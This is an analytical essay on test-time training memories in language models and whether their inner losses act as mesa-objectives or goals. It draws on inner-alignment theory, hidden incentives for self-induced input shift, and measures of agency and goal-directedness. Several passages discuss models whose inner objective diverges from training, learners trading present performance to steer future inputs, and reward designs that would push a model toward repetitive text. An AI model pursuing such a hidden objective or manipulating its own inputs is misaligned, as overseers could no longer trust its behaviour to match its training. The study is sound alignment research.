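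A single novel, which the models may have seen in training, is also a poor test of the benefits of error correction. Recall tests are more demanding. In *Switching Linear Attention* (2026), Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues divide a layer's memory into several matrices and use each matrix's prediction error to decide how much to update it. In models with 374 million parameters and the same total memory size, their basic layer averaged 19.7% on six recall tests, compared with 17.3% for DeltaNet. A mixture of DeltaNet memories, which chooses among them from the input alone, averaged 14.9%. The designs also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't directly measure the error signal's contribution.

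### When extra steps help

With a dot-product loss, extra steps may not make the memory more accurate, which would make the steady decline that Liu and colleagues found less surprising. Suppose a one-number memory starts at 0 and takes three steps of size 1 to store the value 4. Each step adds 4, so the memory returns the correct 4 after one step and 12 after three, but its loss is lower at 12. With squared error, repeated small steps approach the correct value. LaCT rescales its weights, so its answers can't grow without limit, but extra steps probably still strengthen the newest chunk at the expense of older ones.

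The outer network had also learned to read a memory written with the original number of steps. Changing how the memory is written could make even a true store of key-value pairs harder to read. Separating the two effects would require training models with different numbers of steps.

*GradMem* (Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues, 2026) did this with a different kind of memory, a few vectors (usually eight in the retrieval experiments) placed in front of a language model's input. To write a text into these vectors, the model takes several gradient steps on them, each meant to make the text easier to predict. The researchers then remove the text, and the model has to answer a question from the vectors alone. Outer training accounts for how all the other weights affect the gradient steps, so it can prepare both the network and the starting vectors for a particular number of steps.

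In the main task, the text is a list of random two-character keys and values, and the question asks for the value of one key. With 64 pairs in the list, a model trained to take one step answered 58.6% of questions correctly, while a model trained to take five steps answered 99.1%. With 96 pairs, the figures were 32.6% and 88.4%.

Kuratov and colleagues also let models that had not reached 99% accuracy take more steps than in training, without changing any other weights. Accuracy often rose as the loss on the text fell. In a model trained on 64 pairs, the loss fell on the values but hardly changed on the keys, although the loss gives equal weight to both. The model needed only the values to answer, because the question supplied the key. Outer training had thus shaped the memory so that a few steps on a general loss mainly reduced the loss on the part needed for the task.

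The researchers also trained models without the part of the training signal that reflects how other weights affect the memory's gradients. These models still updated their memories by gradient descent, but that alone wasn't enough. With one step and eight pairs, their accuracy was only 12.9%, compared with 99.7% for the full method.

The two results on extra steps are therefore compatible. In GradMem, a lower loss means a more complete record of the text, which the task requires and which outer training has prepared the network to read. In LaCT, a lower dot-product loss doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate answer, and outer training didn't prepare the network for additional steps.

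More steps don't always help in GradMem either. On questions about single Wikipedia sentences, models trained with five steps scored 54.9%, compared with 38.1% for one step. But a second step barely changed how well models predicted ordinary text, and it didn't improve results on bAbI, a set of reasoning questions about short stories. This fits the earlier finding by Di Nepi and colleagues that updating a Titans memory on its own didn't improve accuracy. Whether a model benefits from a lower memory loss depends on what outer training has taught it to do with the memory.

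### Do the memories store and retrieve?

The clearest way to test for storage and retrieval is to give a model pairs it can't know in advance and ask for them later. Kuratov and colleagues also trained small TTT-Linear and LaCT models on their lists of random pairs. With 16 pairs, TTT-Linear answered 96.9% of questions correctly and LaCT 99.9%. With 64 pairs, the averages fell to 38.6% and 62.5%, perhaps because the pairs no longer fit easily into a fixed-size memory. The best of three LaCT runs, however, reached 91.6%.

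Liu and colleagues found most of their evidence against memorization in LaCT, whose loss is a dot product. TTT-Linear normalizes its answers and uses squared error. A model with either loss can therefore learn to store and retrieve pairs when its task requires it. These results don't show that a language model trained on ordinary text uses its memory this way, because outer training then rewards any use of the memory that improves prediction, and looking up pairs is only one possibility.

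Pan and Behrouz (2026) come closer to ordinary use in *Titan-Llama*. They took an already trained language model with about a billion parameters, froze its weights, and gave its first four layers a memory that follows the Titans update. They also cut attention in those layers into segments of 512 tokens. In a test that hid a single fact in each text of 8,000 tokens, the altered model found none of the facts without the memory and 96% with it, nearly as many as the original model.

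The recovery is impressive, but it isn't a clean test of storage because the later layers could still attend to the whole text. The hidden fact may have reached the answer through those layers, while the memory repaired the damage that segmentation had done to the early layers. In a stricter version, Pan and Behrouz restricted attention in the later layers as well. The memory then raised accuracy from 26.8% to 35.2% on questions about long stories and articles, and from 15.8% to 32.3% on questions about clinical documents. The original model scored 43.3% and 54.3%. This is better evidence that the memory carries information over long distances. Measuring how much of the gain comes from updating the memory as the model reads would require keeping the trained memory but turning off its updates, as Hu did with TTT-Linear.

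The loss can also fall without making the contents easy to retrieve. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a test in which a small Titans model learned between 10 and 50 facts. Its training loss converged, which the paper counts as complete memorization, but the model completed only 0% to 40% of the facts correctly when it had to produce the answer itself, and got 45% to 85% right on multiple-choice questions. The paper presents a rival storage system, and the model was tiny, so the results are weak evidence about Titans in general, but they show why a low memory loss can't replace a retrieval test.

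### Titans, Atlas and revised facts

Liu and colleagues expect their conclusions to apply to Titans and Atlas, because both satisfy the conditions of their theorem, but they did not test either design. Hu's interventions on language models cover only TTT-Linear. The theorem may well describe how Titans and Atlas compute their outputs, but the ascent result is less likely to hold for them, because they use squared error, for which no change of sign makes ascent equivalent to descent.

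That makes Titans a good choice for the missing experiment. If a Titans model retrained with ascent predicted and retrieved as well as the original, outer training would have found a way to work without a falling memory loss, and the sign symmetry could not explain the result. If the model did much worse even after careful tuning, the direction of the loss would matter in a realistic language model as well as in Hu's small classifier.

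Neither Hu nor Liu et al. tested whether a trained model can revise a fact. Suppose a text first places Nora's bicycle behind the library and later says she moved it to the station. To say where the bicycle is, a model needs the newer location. A memory that subtracts its old answer should have its greatest advantage over one that only adds in cases like this.

Hu simulated the problem with a plain matrix memory outside any language model. The memory stored an old value and then a new one under nearly the same key, and Hu compared how closely its answer resembled each. With a step size of 1, the delta rule's answer was closer to the new value, but the gap shrank as random noise made the two keys less alike. The additive memory's answer was no closer to one value than the other at any noise level.

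Small steps make revision slow. Hu derives a formula for a memory that writes the old value r times and then the new value r times, with the same key of length 1 and with the two values at right angles. If the step size is η and q = (1 − η)ʳ, the answer's cosine similarity to the new value exceeds its similarity to the old one by

(1 − q) / √(1 + q²)

A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the answer points entirely toward the new value. With a step size of 0.01, the score is only 0.07 after ten writes of each value and about 0.60 after a hundred. In the smaller TTT-Linear model, the comparable step sizes were typically between about 0.001 and 0.04, depending on the layer. Normalization and updates in groups prevent a direct conversion, so we can't calculate from these numbers how many times a text would have to repeat that the bicycle is at the station.

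Lee and colleagues include a recall test in which one key has different values in different contexts. But the model has to keep all the values and choose the right one for each context, so the test doesn't require it to replace an outdated value.

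## What changes when the memory learns its own update rule or predicts the next token?

Some designs divide the work between engineers and outer training differently from TTT-Linear, Titans and MesaNet. In some of them, outer training determines more of the task, or the memory produces its own targets as it processes text. Others train ordinary network layers on the current input text instead of using keys and values. These designs are the hardest test for the reply that a memory loss can't be a mesa-objective because engineers wrote it.

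### Letting training choose the practice task

A network can train on a new, unlabeled image by using a substitute task whose answer is in the image itself, such as filling in a hidden patch. Researchers used to search by trial and error for substitute tasks that also improved classification. In 2023, a year before they built TTT-Linear for language, Sun and colleagues used outer training to find the task instead.

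Their inner loop reconstructs tokens, which here are patches or single pixels. A learned function alters the token, the memory processes the altered version, and a learned decoder turns the result back into a token. The loss is the squared distance between this token and the original. Only the memory's weights change while the network processes an image. Outer training optimizes the function, the decoder and usually the memory's starting weights for how well the network classifies images after the memory's weights have been updated.

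Suppose a token has two entries, brightness and redness. If the function removes the redness, the memory has to learn how redness relates to brightness in this image. If the function keeps both entries, the memory can learn to copy them. If the decoder can only produce redness, updates can't change the error in brightness, so the memory learns only from the error in redness. Nobody has to choose among these tasks in advance, and Sun and colleagues call the inner objective "mostly learned".

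Engineers still fixed the squared error, the step size and the target, which is always the token itself. In the linear version, the function and the decoder serve the same purpose as the key and value projections, so learning the task gives outer training no more freedom than it has in later layers. Every task it can learn concerns a token already in the image, so no setting of the function or the decoder produces an objective about the label or a later image.

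The learned task helped. On ImageNet images cut into 196 patches, a network with two-layer memories classified 74.6% correctly, compared with 72.8% for linear memories and 76.5% for self-attention. A smaller network processed the images as 50,176 single pixels, too many for self-attention. Two-layer memories scored 61.9% on this version and linear ones 50.0%. Dividing the pixels into four groups and taking a step on each raised the score to 65.2% without extra computation.

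Sun and colleagues call two tasks "aligned" if getting better at one improves performance on the other. This is weaker than inner alignment, because reconstruction error and classification error remain different. A task that helps on the training images might also stop helping on unusual ones.

### Memories that produce their own targets

In a Titans layer, the projections stay the same throughout a text, so at the bottom of the network the word "lock" gets much the same key in a history of canals as in the story of Nora's bicycle, although higher layers can use the context to tell the two apart. Behrouz and colleagues designed Hope, the main model in *Nested Learning*, to remove this limit. Hope replaces most of the projections with memories. It has five memories, all of which change as the text goes on. One turns the token into a key, another turns it into a value, two set the step size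 and the fraction of old content to keep, and the fifth stores the content that the layer reads with a query.

Each memory M in Hope also produces its own target. An ordinary memory learns to output the value v when given the key k. M instead processes v first and uses the result, M(v), as its target. The update then moves M(k), its output for the key, toward M(v).

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionHOPE*, apply the same idea to images and write out the update for memories that are plain matrices:

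Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ (αI − η kkᵀ − η (k − v)kᵀ)

Here α is the fraction to keep, η is the step size and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The second term removes part of the old answer for k, as in the delta rule. The third term is the gradient step on the squared error between M(k) and M(v).

The bracket is the same for all five memories, so the same matrix, computed from the current token, multiplies each of them. A memory that starts at zero therefore stays at zero whatever the input. A delta-rule memory can start at zero because a value such as 10 enters it directly, but these memories can only transform the starting weights they got from outer training.

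The squared error alone hardly constrains what such a memory should contain. A matrix of zeros would be useless, yet it would have no error on any pair, since it would map both the key and the value to 0. Engineers specified that the two outputs should match, but what they should both be depends on weights learned in outer training and since changed by the text. Of the memories so far, this one comes closest to having an objective that nobody specified.

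| Part of the self-modifying layer | During a text | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Content memory | Changes | Starting weights from outer training, then the text |
| Maps from token to key, value, step size and fraction kept | Change | Starting weights from outer training, then the text |
| Target of each memory | Changes | The memory's current weights, applied to the value |
| Map from token to query | Fixed | Outer training |
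| Squared error and form of the update | Fixed | Engineers |
| Number of tokens between updates | Fixed | Engineers |

The objective still concerns only the current token. Its gradient treats the target as fixed and leaves out how a change to the key memory will affect later keys. Outer training does respond to these effects because it measures prediction over the whole text, so it can favor starting weights from which the memories develop in useful ways.

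Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, write that Hope has "infinite, looped learning levels", but the equations describe a more limited system in which five memories follow one update rule. The memories supply the quantities that go into the rule, but none of them can change its form.

Hope predicts text better than Titans. With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, its perplexity on Wikipedia articles was 14.39, against 15.60 for Titans, and its average accuracy on language tests was 58.04%, against 56.82%. Behrouz and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each model, which makes the comparison fairer than the ones in the Titans paper. In a separate test of Hope's parts, replacing the value memory with a fixed projection raised average perplexity from 12.24 to 13.90, and doing the same to the key memory raised it to 13.77. The adaptive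 keys and values therefore seem to matter, but these tests can't separate the benefit of adapting them from the benefit of self-generated targets.

### Keeping the feedback under control

When memories produce the quantities used in their own updates, errors can compound. Suppose a one-number memory keeps 0.9 of its content, the key is 1, the value is 5 and the step size is 0.5. The bracket in the update is 0.9 − 0.5 + 2 = 2.4, so the memory grows to 2.4 times its size. Ten such tokens would multiply it by more than 6,000 even if the value stayed at 5. But the value memory grows by the same factor, so later values are larger and the growth speeds up.

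Peng and colleagues prevent this by capping the step size. The cap gets stricter as the key and value move further apart and as the memory keeps more of its old content. In the example, the cap is 0.1 / 4 = 0.025, which brings the bracket down to 0.9 − 0.025 + 0.1 = 0.975. They prove that with this cap and a second limit to prevent overshooting when the old answer is removed, no memory grows beyond its starting size.

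Without the cap, training broke down numerically early on. Without the second limit, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 82.3%, probably because that limit changed only 0.0044% of updates. The researchers also tried a hard cap, which cuts larger steps to the limit and leaves smaller ones unchanged. In that version, the learned step size exceeded the limit in about half of all updates, so the engineers' formula often overrode the memory that was supposed to control learning.

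Self-modification improved accuracy only slightly in this setting. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 81.7% when the maps that produce the key, value, step size and retained fraction were all held fixed during an image. The instability also may not occur in every model of this type. VisionHOPE uses matrix memories on images, while Hope uses two-layer networks on text, and Behrouz and colleagues trained Hope without this cap. The proof limits only the size of the memories. It does not guarantee what they will store or whether their targets will remain useful on unfamiliar inputs.

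### Layers that update at different speeds

Hope's other component, the continuum memory system, is a chain of ordinary network layers that update on different schedules. One layer might change every few hundred tokens and the next every few thousand. If a fast layer overwrites something, a slower one may still hold it. In one version, a fast layer returns to its starting weights at the end of each stretch of text, and the next slower level learns what those starting weights should be, so they can also change while the model is in use.

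These layers use the task's loss, which for language is next-token prediction, and have no keys, values or self-generated targets. Peng and colleagues left the component out of VisionHOPE because an image has no obvious equivalent of the next token.

Hope's continual-learning results come from this component, not from the self-modifying memories. Behrouz and colleagues took Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, kept their standard attention, gave their feedforward layers different update schedules, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The models then had three tasks in which they learned categories that arrived in stages: 150 categories of requests to a digital assistant, 77 of questions to a bank and 70 of encyclopedia entries. The adapted models were more accurate on all three than the same models with fixed layers and examples in their input, and they also beat two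 established continual-learning methods.

In a harder test, models had to learn Manchu and Kalamang one after the other from their input, then translate phrases from both into English. A model with fixed layers lost most of what it had learned and fell back on its original training. A model with three extra levels of memory nearly matched the fixed model's scores from learning each language separately.

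The benefit for plain retrieval is less consistent. Behrouz and colleagues also trained standard transformers from scratch with and without the layered memory. In texts of 16,000 tokens, the memory raised the share of passkeys the model found from 79.8% to 100%. When the text contained many similar keys, the score was 60.8% with the memory and 61.4% without it. They write that forgetting is not "solved" in general, since a network of limited size has to discard something to make room.

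### Training the network itself on the next token

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, by Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, makes next-token prediction the only inner loss. Suppose a network without attention processes "Nora locked her" one token at a time. When it reaches "her", it has no record of "Nora". With test-time training, the network first predicts the word after "Nora", compares its prediction with "locked", and takes a gradient step. It then predicts the word after "locked", compares that prediction with "her", and takes another step. When it predicts the word after "her", its weights contain some information about the earlier words.

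Outer training runs this procedure on many texts. It scores each prediction before the network updates on the correct token, averages the scores, and adjusts the starting weights to improve the average. This requires computing how the starting weights affect every later update, which means taking gradients of gradients. Dynamic evaluation, an older method, also updates a model as it reads, but trains the starting weights as if no updates would follow. In a small network without attention, dynamic evaluation helped only slightly, while the end-to-end method did almost as well as full attention.

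The full-sized models take one step per 1,000 tokens. Between steps, they rely on attention over the most recent 8,000 tokens. Only the feedforward layers in the last quarter of the network change. Updating the attention layers as well made outer training unstable. Each updated part of the network also has a second feedforward layer that stays fixed, so that the updates don't erase knowledge from the original training.

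Tandon and colleagues also reached this design by starting with a key-value memory and replacing its loss. In models with 760 million parameters, attention over recent tokens alone had a prediction loss of 2.827. Adding a key-value memory lowered it to 2.819, and switching the inner loss to next-token prediction lowered it to 2.806. The switch improved perplexity by only about 1.3%, but that was a larger improvement than adding the key-value memory had produced.

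With 3 billion parameters, the end-to-end model kept the same advantage over full attention as the context grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, while Gated DeltaNet fell behind. At 128,000 tokens, the end-to-end model also processed its input 2.7 times as fast as full attention, though training on short texts took 3.4 times as long.

The model was already ahead in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, so not all of its advantage comes from what it learns during a text. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights only have to suit the beginning of a text, because later updates will adapt them to the rest. If that is right, outer training has selected weights that depend on the inner loop even before it runs.

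The updates do little for exact recall. In a test with a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens, full attention retrieved it 99% of the time, the end-to-end model 6%, and the same network with attention over recent tokens but no updates 7%. An arbitrary string helps little with predicting the rest of a book, so a loss that rewards prediction does little to make the model retain it. A model could get better at continuing Nora's story and still be unable to recall where she left the bicycle.

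### Same loss, different data

The end-to-end design seems to match the inner objective to the base objective most closely, because both measure next-token prediction. However, they apply to different tokens. An inner step lowers the loss on tokens the model has already processed, while outer training scores its predictions of tokens it has not yet processed. If a chapter mentions Nora in every paragraph, a gradient step on it makes her name more likely, which lowers the loss on that chapter but hurts prediction if the next chapter is about someone else. Outer training can find starting weights from which such steps usually help, but only for the kinds of text in the training data.

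Training has less influence over the inner objective here than in TTT-Linear, because there are no learned keys and values and the target is the actual next token. Engineers specified the whole loss, which strengthens the reply that they wrote the objective. Training still selects how the network changes when it takes a step on that loss.

In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026) start with models that have already finished ordinary training. Their memory still fits a value rather than predicting the next token directly, but they compute that value from the model's internal state at the next position. This ties the target to the next token, but a learned projection determines which aspects of that state the memory has to match.

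The memory is also harder to identify in an end-to-end model. The weights that change as the model reads a text belong to ordinary layers that also hold knowledge from training. The loss is computed at the end of the network, so each gradient passes through attention layers before reaching those weights. Engineers restored some of the separation between the memory and the rest of the model by adding the fixed second layer.

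In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, this inner loop resembles a base optimizer more than a mesa-optimizer. Like ordinary training, it adjusts the weights of a network that makes predictions, which leaves a slightly different network for the rest of the text. If that network has its own objective, that objective could still differ from next-token prediction. A text of 128,000 tokens allows only about 128 steps, which is probably too few to build a planner from nothing, but even a few steps could strengthen or weaken behavior that outer training had already produced.

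*GradLev* (2026) describes the same two loops and adds learned coefficients to the update rule. These coefficients stay fixed once the model is in use. The test-time gradient treats earlier updates as constants, so each step responds only to the error in the current prediction. As in Hope, only outer training accounts for how an update affects later ones.

### When the model trains on its own output

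An end-to-end model also learns from text it has written. After generating a full batch of 1,000 tokens, it takes a gradient step on them, as it would on any other text. It could therefore, in principle, lower its later loss by writing text that is easy to predict. Outer training didn't reward this, because it used existing texts, where the model's predictions don't affect the next token.

Tandon and colleagues tested the effect by having models continue passages from books for 8,000 tokens, then used a separate language model to measure how predictable the continuations were. The end-to-end model's text was more predictable than the full-attention model's, and about 20 samples looked reasonable to the researchers. Text can be predictable because it is coherent or because it is dull, so this measure can't rule out a drift toward blandness.

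Training with rewards can make the inner and outer objectives differ again. In *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026), a model takes gradient steps on a set of reasoning attempts at a question and then writes a final solution. The inner loss is next-token prediction on the attempts. Outer training either teaches the model to reproduce reference solutions or rewards it for correct answers. If most of the attempts contain the same mistake, becoming more likely to repeat it lowers the model's inner loss, but also lowers its reward if the mistake reaches the final answer. The reward therefore favors starting weights that still lead to correct answers after the model trains on flawed attempts. Engineers choose the inner loss and the reward, but they don't specify what the model should learn from the attempts.

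## Does its loss make the memory goal-directed?

Even if the memory is an optimizer, its objective might not be a goal, because an objective can guide a calculation without guiding behavior toward any outcome. MesaNet's solver has the best claim to being an optimizer, since it works in rounds on one problem until a check succeeds. Hubinger and colleagues ultimately worry about optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective, but they leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

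### What the loss ranks

Their paper summarizes the relation between the two objectives in a formula:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

A policy π is a rule that gives an output for every input, and E is the average over the situations the model meets. The first half describes training, which picks the weights θ whose policy scores highest on the base objective. The second half describes the model, which, given weights θ, adopts the policy that scores highest on its mesa-objective.

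For a matrix memory that fits its newest pair exactly, the closest counterpart to the second half is

Mₜ = argmin_M ½‖Mkₜ − vₜ‖², and then oₜ = Mₜqₜ

The loss ranks memory states. The output oₜ comes afterwards, from a query that doesn't appear in the loss.

Suppose the key is (1, 0) and the value is the number 4. The memories (4, 0) and (4, 100) both return 4 for this key, so both have zero loss. But for the query (0, 1), the first memory outputs 0 and the second outputs 100. The loss does not depend on the output for this query. That output is determined by the memory's earlier second entry, because a gradient step on this pair leaves that entry unchanged.

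Even if a memory state counts as a kind of policy, so that the loss ranks policies as the formula requires, it ranks them only by their answer to a single key, whereas the mesa-objective in the formula scores a policy by its expected results over all the situations it will face. If the query equals the key, the loss also ranks outputs, and the best output is the value. But the outer network has just computed that value, so the layer would only return a vector it had already received.

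### Would the memory favor repetitive text?

A memory has a lower loss on repetitive text. Suppose a one-number memory starts at zero and uses the same unit key every time, with a step size of 1. Its loss before each write is ½(v − m)², where m is the stored number and v is the new value. If the values are 4, 4, 4, 4, the losses are 8, 0, 0 and 0, for a total of 8. If the values are 4, 10, 4, 10, the losses are 8, 18, 18 and 18, for a total of 62. A system whose goal was low memory loss, and which had some influence over the text, would steer toward repetitive text.

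Consider how a write could affect the loss on the next token. The full derivative has three parts:

dℓₜ₊₁/dMₜ = ∂ℓₜ₊₁/∂Mₜ + (∂ℓₜ₊₁/∂kₜ₊₁)(dkₜ₊₁/dMₜ) + (∂ℓₜ₊₁/∂vₜ₊₁)(dvₜ₊₁/dMₜ)

The first part is the effect of having better weights when the next pair arrives. The other two are the effect of changing the next pair itself, and any incentive to produce repetitive text would have to come from them. The memory's update contains none of the three, because it follows the gradient of ℓₜ with respect to the memory's weights and treats the current key and value as fixed.

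In the basic design, the last two parts are zero anyway when the model reads an existing text. A layer's keys and values come from the token and the layers below, and the memory's output goes to the layers above, so a memory can change what higher memories have to store but not its own later key-value pairs. Hope is an exception because its memories produce later keys and values, but its updates also leave out that effect.

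The memory doesn't even minimize its own loss over a fixed text. In the 4, 10, 4, 10 example, moving to 8 after the first value and staying there would reduce the total loss from 62 to 20. The delta rule with a step size of 1 keeps jumping between 4 and 10 for as long as the pattern continues. Outer training could reduce the step size so that the memory settles between the two values, but it would do so only if this improved next-token prediction.

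The projections aren't trained to lower the memory loss either, because outer training adjusts them according to prediction error. If they were trained to lower the memory loss, they could do so by making every value zero. A memory that started at zero would then have no error on any text, but it would be useless. Memory loss and prediction error can also move in opposite directions. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* found that extra steps lowered the memory loss but worsened the predictions.

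### When the model writes its own text

When a model generates text, the memory can affect its later inputs. The memory's output changes the probabilities of the next token, and the token the model picks produces the next key and value. If the memory has stored "bicycle", the model may be more likely to write "bicycle" again. The memory's error will then be small, because the new key-value pair is similar to one it already stores. This loop could look as if the memory were steering the text to keep its error low.

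An engineer could test this by changing how tokens become keys and values, so that repeated words produce large errors and new words produce small ones. A system that aimed at low loss would start to favor new words. But the update rule here would stay the same, and any change in the model's output would be a side effect of the memory's different contents.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from text it has written, so training includes the effect of its outputs on its later inputs. However, the reward determines which outputs become more likely. Suppose a model makes notes on a story before answering a question about it. Notes that repeat one sentence would give a low memory loss, while notes that list many different facts would give a high one. If only the varied notes lead to correct answers, training makes them more likely despite their higher memory loss. A reward for length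 might instead lead the model to fill the page with one repeated sentence. The memory loss would then fall as a side effect of the reward.

Seemingly harmless details of training can affect whether a learner exploits an opportunity to change its own future inputs. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied this with learners that should consider only the present. They call an incentive "present" if some behavior would improve performance, "revealed" if the learner would learn that behavior given enough capacity and experience, and "pursued" if the learner behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is "hidden".

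In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers, both zero on average, so the best prediction for each is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes all the randomness from the other at the next step. This adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and later reduces it by the second number's whole variance. In another test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point in the current round, but having cooperated in the previous round adds a full point. Always cooperating averages 0 points per round, compared with −0.5 for always defecting.

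Ordinary gradient-based learners almost never gave up present performance for later gains. Learners in large populations often did when trained with an outer loop called population-based training, although each one still learned only from its present loss or reward. This loop runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, and randomly varies their settings. In a simulated news recommender, the same loop raised accuracy faster and also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in learners with accuracy above 60%.

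A test-time memory also has an inner loop that ignores the future and an outer loop that can take it into account. The important difference is what the outer loop measures. In these experiments, the outer loop selected learners by the same kind of performance that the inner loop improved. In a language model with a basic memory, outer training measures next-token prediction or reward, not the memory loss. If an engineer added a bonus for low memory loss to the reward, repetitive text would receive more reward, and reinforcement learning could teach the model to write it without any change to the memory's update rule.

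Krueger and colleagues also found a case without an outer loop, which is a reason not to rely too much on the inner gradient. They trained an agent on the prisoner's dilemma with Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each action, and set it to ignore future rewards. In this simple form, Q-learning is a delta-rule memory whose keys are actions and whose values are rewards. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Because it rarely changed its action, it mostly cooperated after cooperating, for a reward of 0, or defected after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. The stored estimates therefore made cooperation look better than it was in any single round. Neither the memory's loss nor the rule for choosing an action included future rewards, but together they produced behavior that looked like giving up reward now to get more later.

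The researchers tried to hide the incentive again by rotating learners through copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited another. This worked well in the two simple tests but not in the news recommender. Clearing a language model's memory after each text limits long-term effects somewhat similarly, but can't rule them out within a text.

### Would the memory act differently if its actions had other effects?

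In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turn this sort of experiment into a definition. They define an agent as a system that would choose its actions by a different rule if those actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A thermostat isn't an agent either, because it would keep switching the heater on when the room was cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room.

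The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most reinforcement learning agents the same way. The trained policy is frozen and would not adapt if the effects of its actions changed, but the training process would produce a different policy.

A test-time memory gives much the same result as the thermostat. If an engineer reverses the sign of the memory's output before it reaches the next layer, the memory keeps storing the same content and the predictions get worse. If outer training resumes, it can correct the sign elsewhere in the network, much as it could when researchers retrained LaCT with reversed updates. Memory and training together therefore adapt to keep predictions accurate, not to keep the memory loss low.

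A different choice of variables makes the memory look more like an agent. Kenton and colleagues give the example of actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates the reward each action will bring. The critic learns by reducing the squared difference between its estimate and the actual reward. Their method classifies the critic as an agent in its own right, with the negative of that squared error as its utility. A delta-rule memory also reduces a squared error, and its answers adapt to changes in the values paired with a key.

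If we treat the memory's answer as its decision and the memory loss as its utility, whether the memory counts as an agent depends on how engineers wrote the code. Some layers compute their update by differentiating a loss. If an engineer changes the target in that loss from v to 2v, the memory's answers change, and if the loss no longer depends on the answer, the updates stop. Kenton and colleagues look for this pattern in an agent. Other layers hard-code the delta rule, so changing the loss has no effect because the program never uses it. The two kinds of layer would give the same outputs on every text, but only the first would count as an agent.

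Kenton and colleagues accept that their classification depends on which variables the model includes. If we choose the variables that most favor calling the memory an agent, it counts as one, but its utility covers only its answer to the current key, not which text comes next.

The actor-critic example also shows that analyzing one part in isolation can be misleading. The actor follows the critic's advice, and together they influence the environment and the reward. A diagram that treats the critic as the only agent wrongly suggests that the system has no incentive to influence either. Similarly, a memory that doesn't steer the text could be part of a model that does.

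### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a number instead of a yes-or-no answer. They ask how much better one can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it pursues a given utility than by guessing at random. For a single decision with n options, the score is

E[log p(d) − log(1/n)]

where d is the system's actual choice and p is the probability that the best-fitting model of a goal-seeker gives it. The model may be more or less competent, so imperfect behavior can still score above zero. If a mouse can go left or right and always goes toward the cheese, it scores log 2, about 0.69. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19, and if it moves at random, it scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure counts consistent opposition as equally strong evidence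 of deliberate choice.

A system provably scores zero for goal-directedness toward a utility it can't affect. When a basic memory reads a fixed text, its writes can't change which keys and values arrive later at its own layer, so its score for making that text repetitive is exactly zero.

During generation, the proof no longer applies, and the score could be positive. If storing a word happened to make the model repeat it, we might be able to predict some of the memory's writes by assuming that it aims at repetition. This would still be weak evidence of a goal, because the measure uses only behavior in observed situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those Kenton and colleagues use might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the observed behavior.

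If we use the fit itself as the utility, a memory can easily get a perfect score. A memory that has 256 possible answers and always returns the correct value scores log 256, about 5.5, the maximum for a decision with 256 options. A computer program that assigns the value to an array entry and reads it back gets the same score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that if the set of possible utilities is broad enough, every deterministic system is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so they advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about bottle caps, whose behavior perfectly fits the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

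Another of their theorems explains why a memory's contents can look like a goal when they are only a means. Suppose a network writes "bicycle" into its memory so that it can predict the word later, and the memory is the only route by which the write can affect that prediction. The network will then score at least as high when the target is the memory's contents as when it is the later prediction. A high score for filling the memory in a particular way therefore doesn't show that filling it that way is a goal in itself.

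### Selection and control

The thermostat example suggests that a system can keep correcting errors without searching. In *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019), safety researcher Abram Demski says the word "optimizer" covers two different things. A selection process can try many candidates, gets feedback on each, and has to get only the final choice right. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path on which every decision counts and earlier decisions change which later ones are possible. In his view, the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer includes selection but not control.

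A missile may track its target with a simple model of the world and steer by a formula, without any search. It would then have no goal in the 2019 sense, even though it changes course to follow its target. That is a good reason to doubt that goal-directedness requires search. There is equally good reason to doubt that search is sufficient, because MesaNet's solver searches thoroughly for a vector inside one layer but has no outcome to steer toward.

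Test-time memories have some features of both selection and control. Demski counts gradient descent as selection, and *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* uses it as a central example of search, with the thermostat as a central counterexample. But Demski also describes selection as typically offline, where only the end result counts, and control as typically online, where each result counts. A memory runs gradient descent online. The model reads from the memory throughout the text, so a bad write can cause a bad prediction at once, and the layer can't go back and try a different write.

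A delta-rule memory also resembles a thermostat in correcting its errors, which is why it could pass Flint's test when the same pairs kept returning. But a thermostat's heater changes the room that its sensor measures, while the memory's correction changes only the memory and the answers it gives. The outer network gives the memory a new target at every token.

Demski later applied the distinction to trained models, separating "mesa-searchers" from "mesa-controllers". Controllers seemed less worrying to him at first because they don't plan by searching a model of the world. He changed his mind after reading about agents that kept getting better at new tasks while their weights were frozen. If these agents had learned a reinforcement learning algorithm of their own, they might adapt in clever and unexpected ways even without search.

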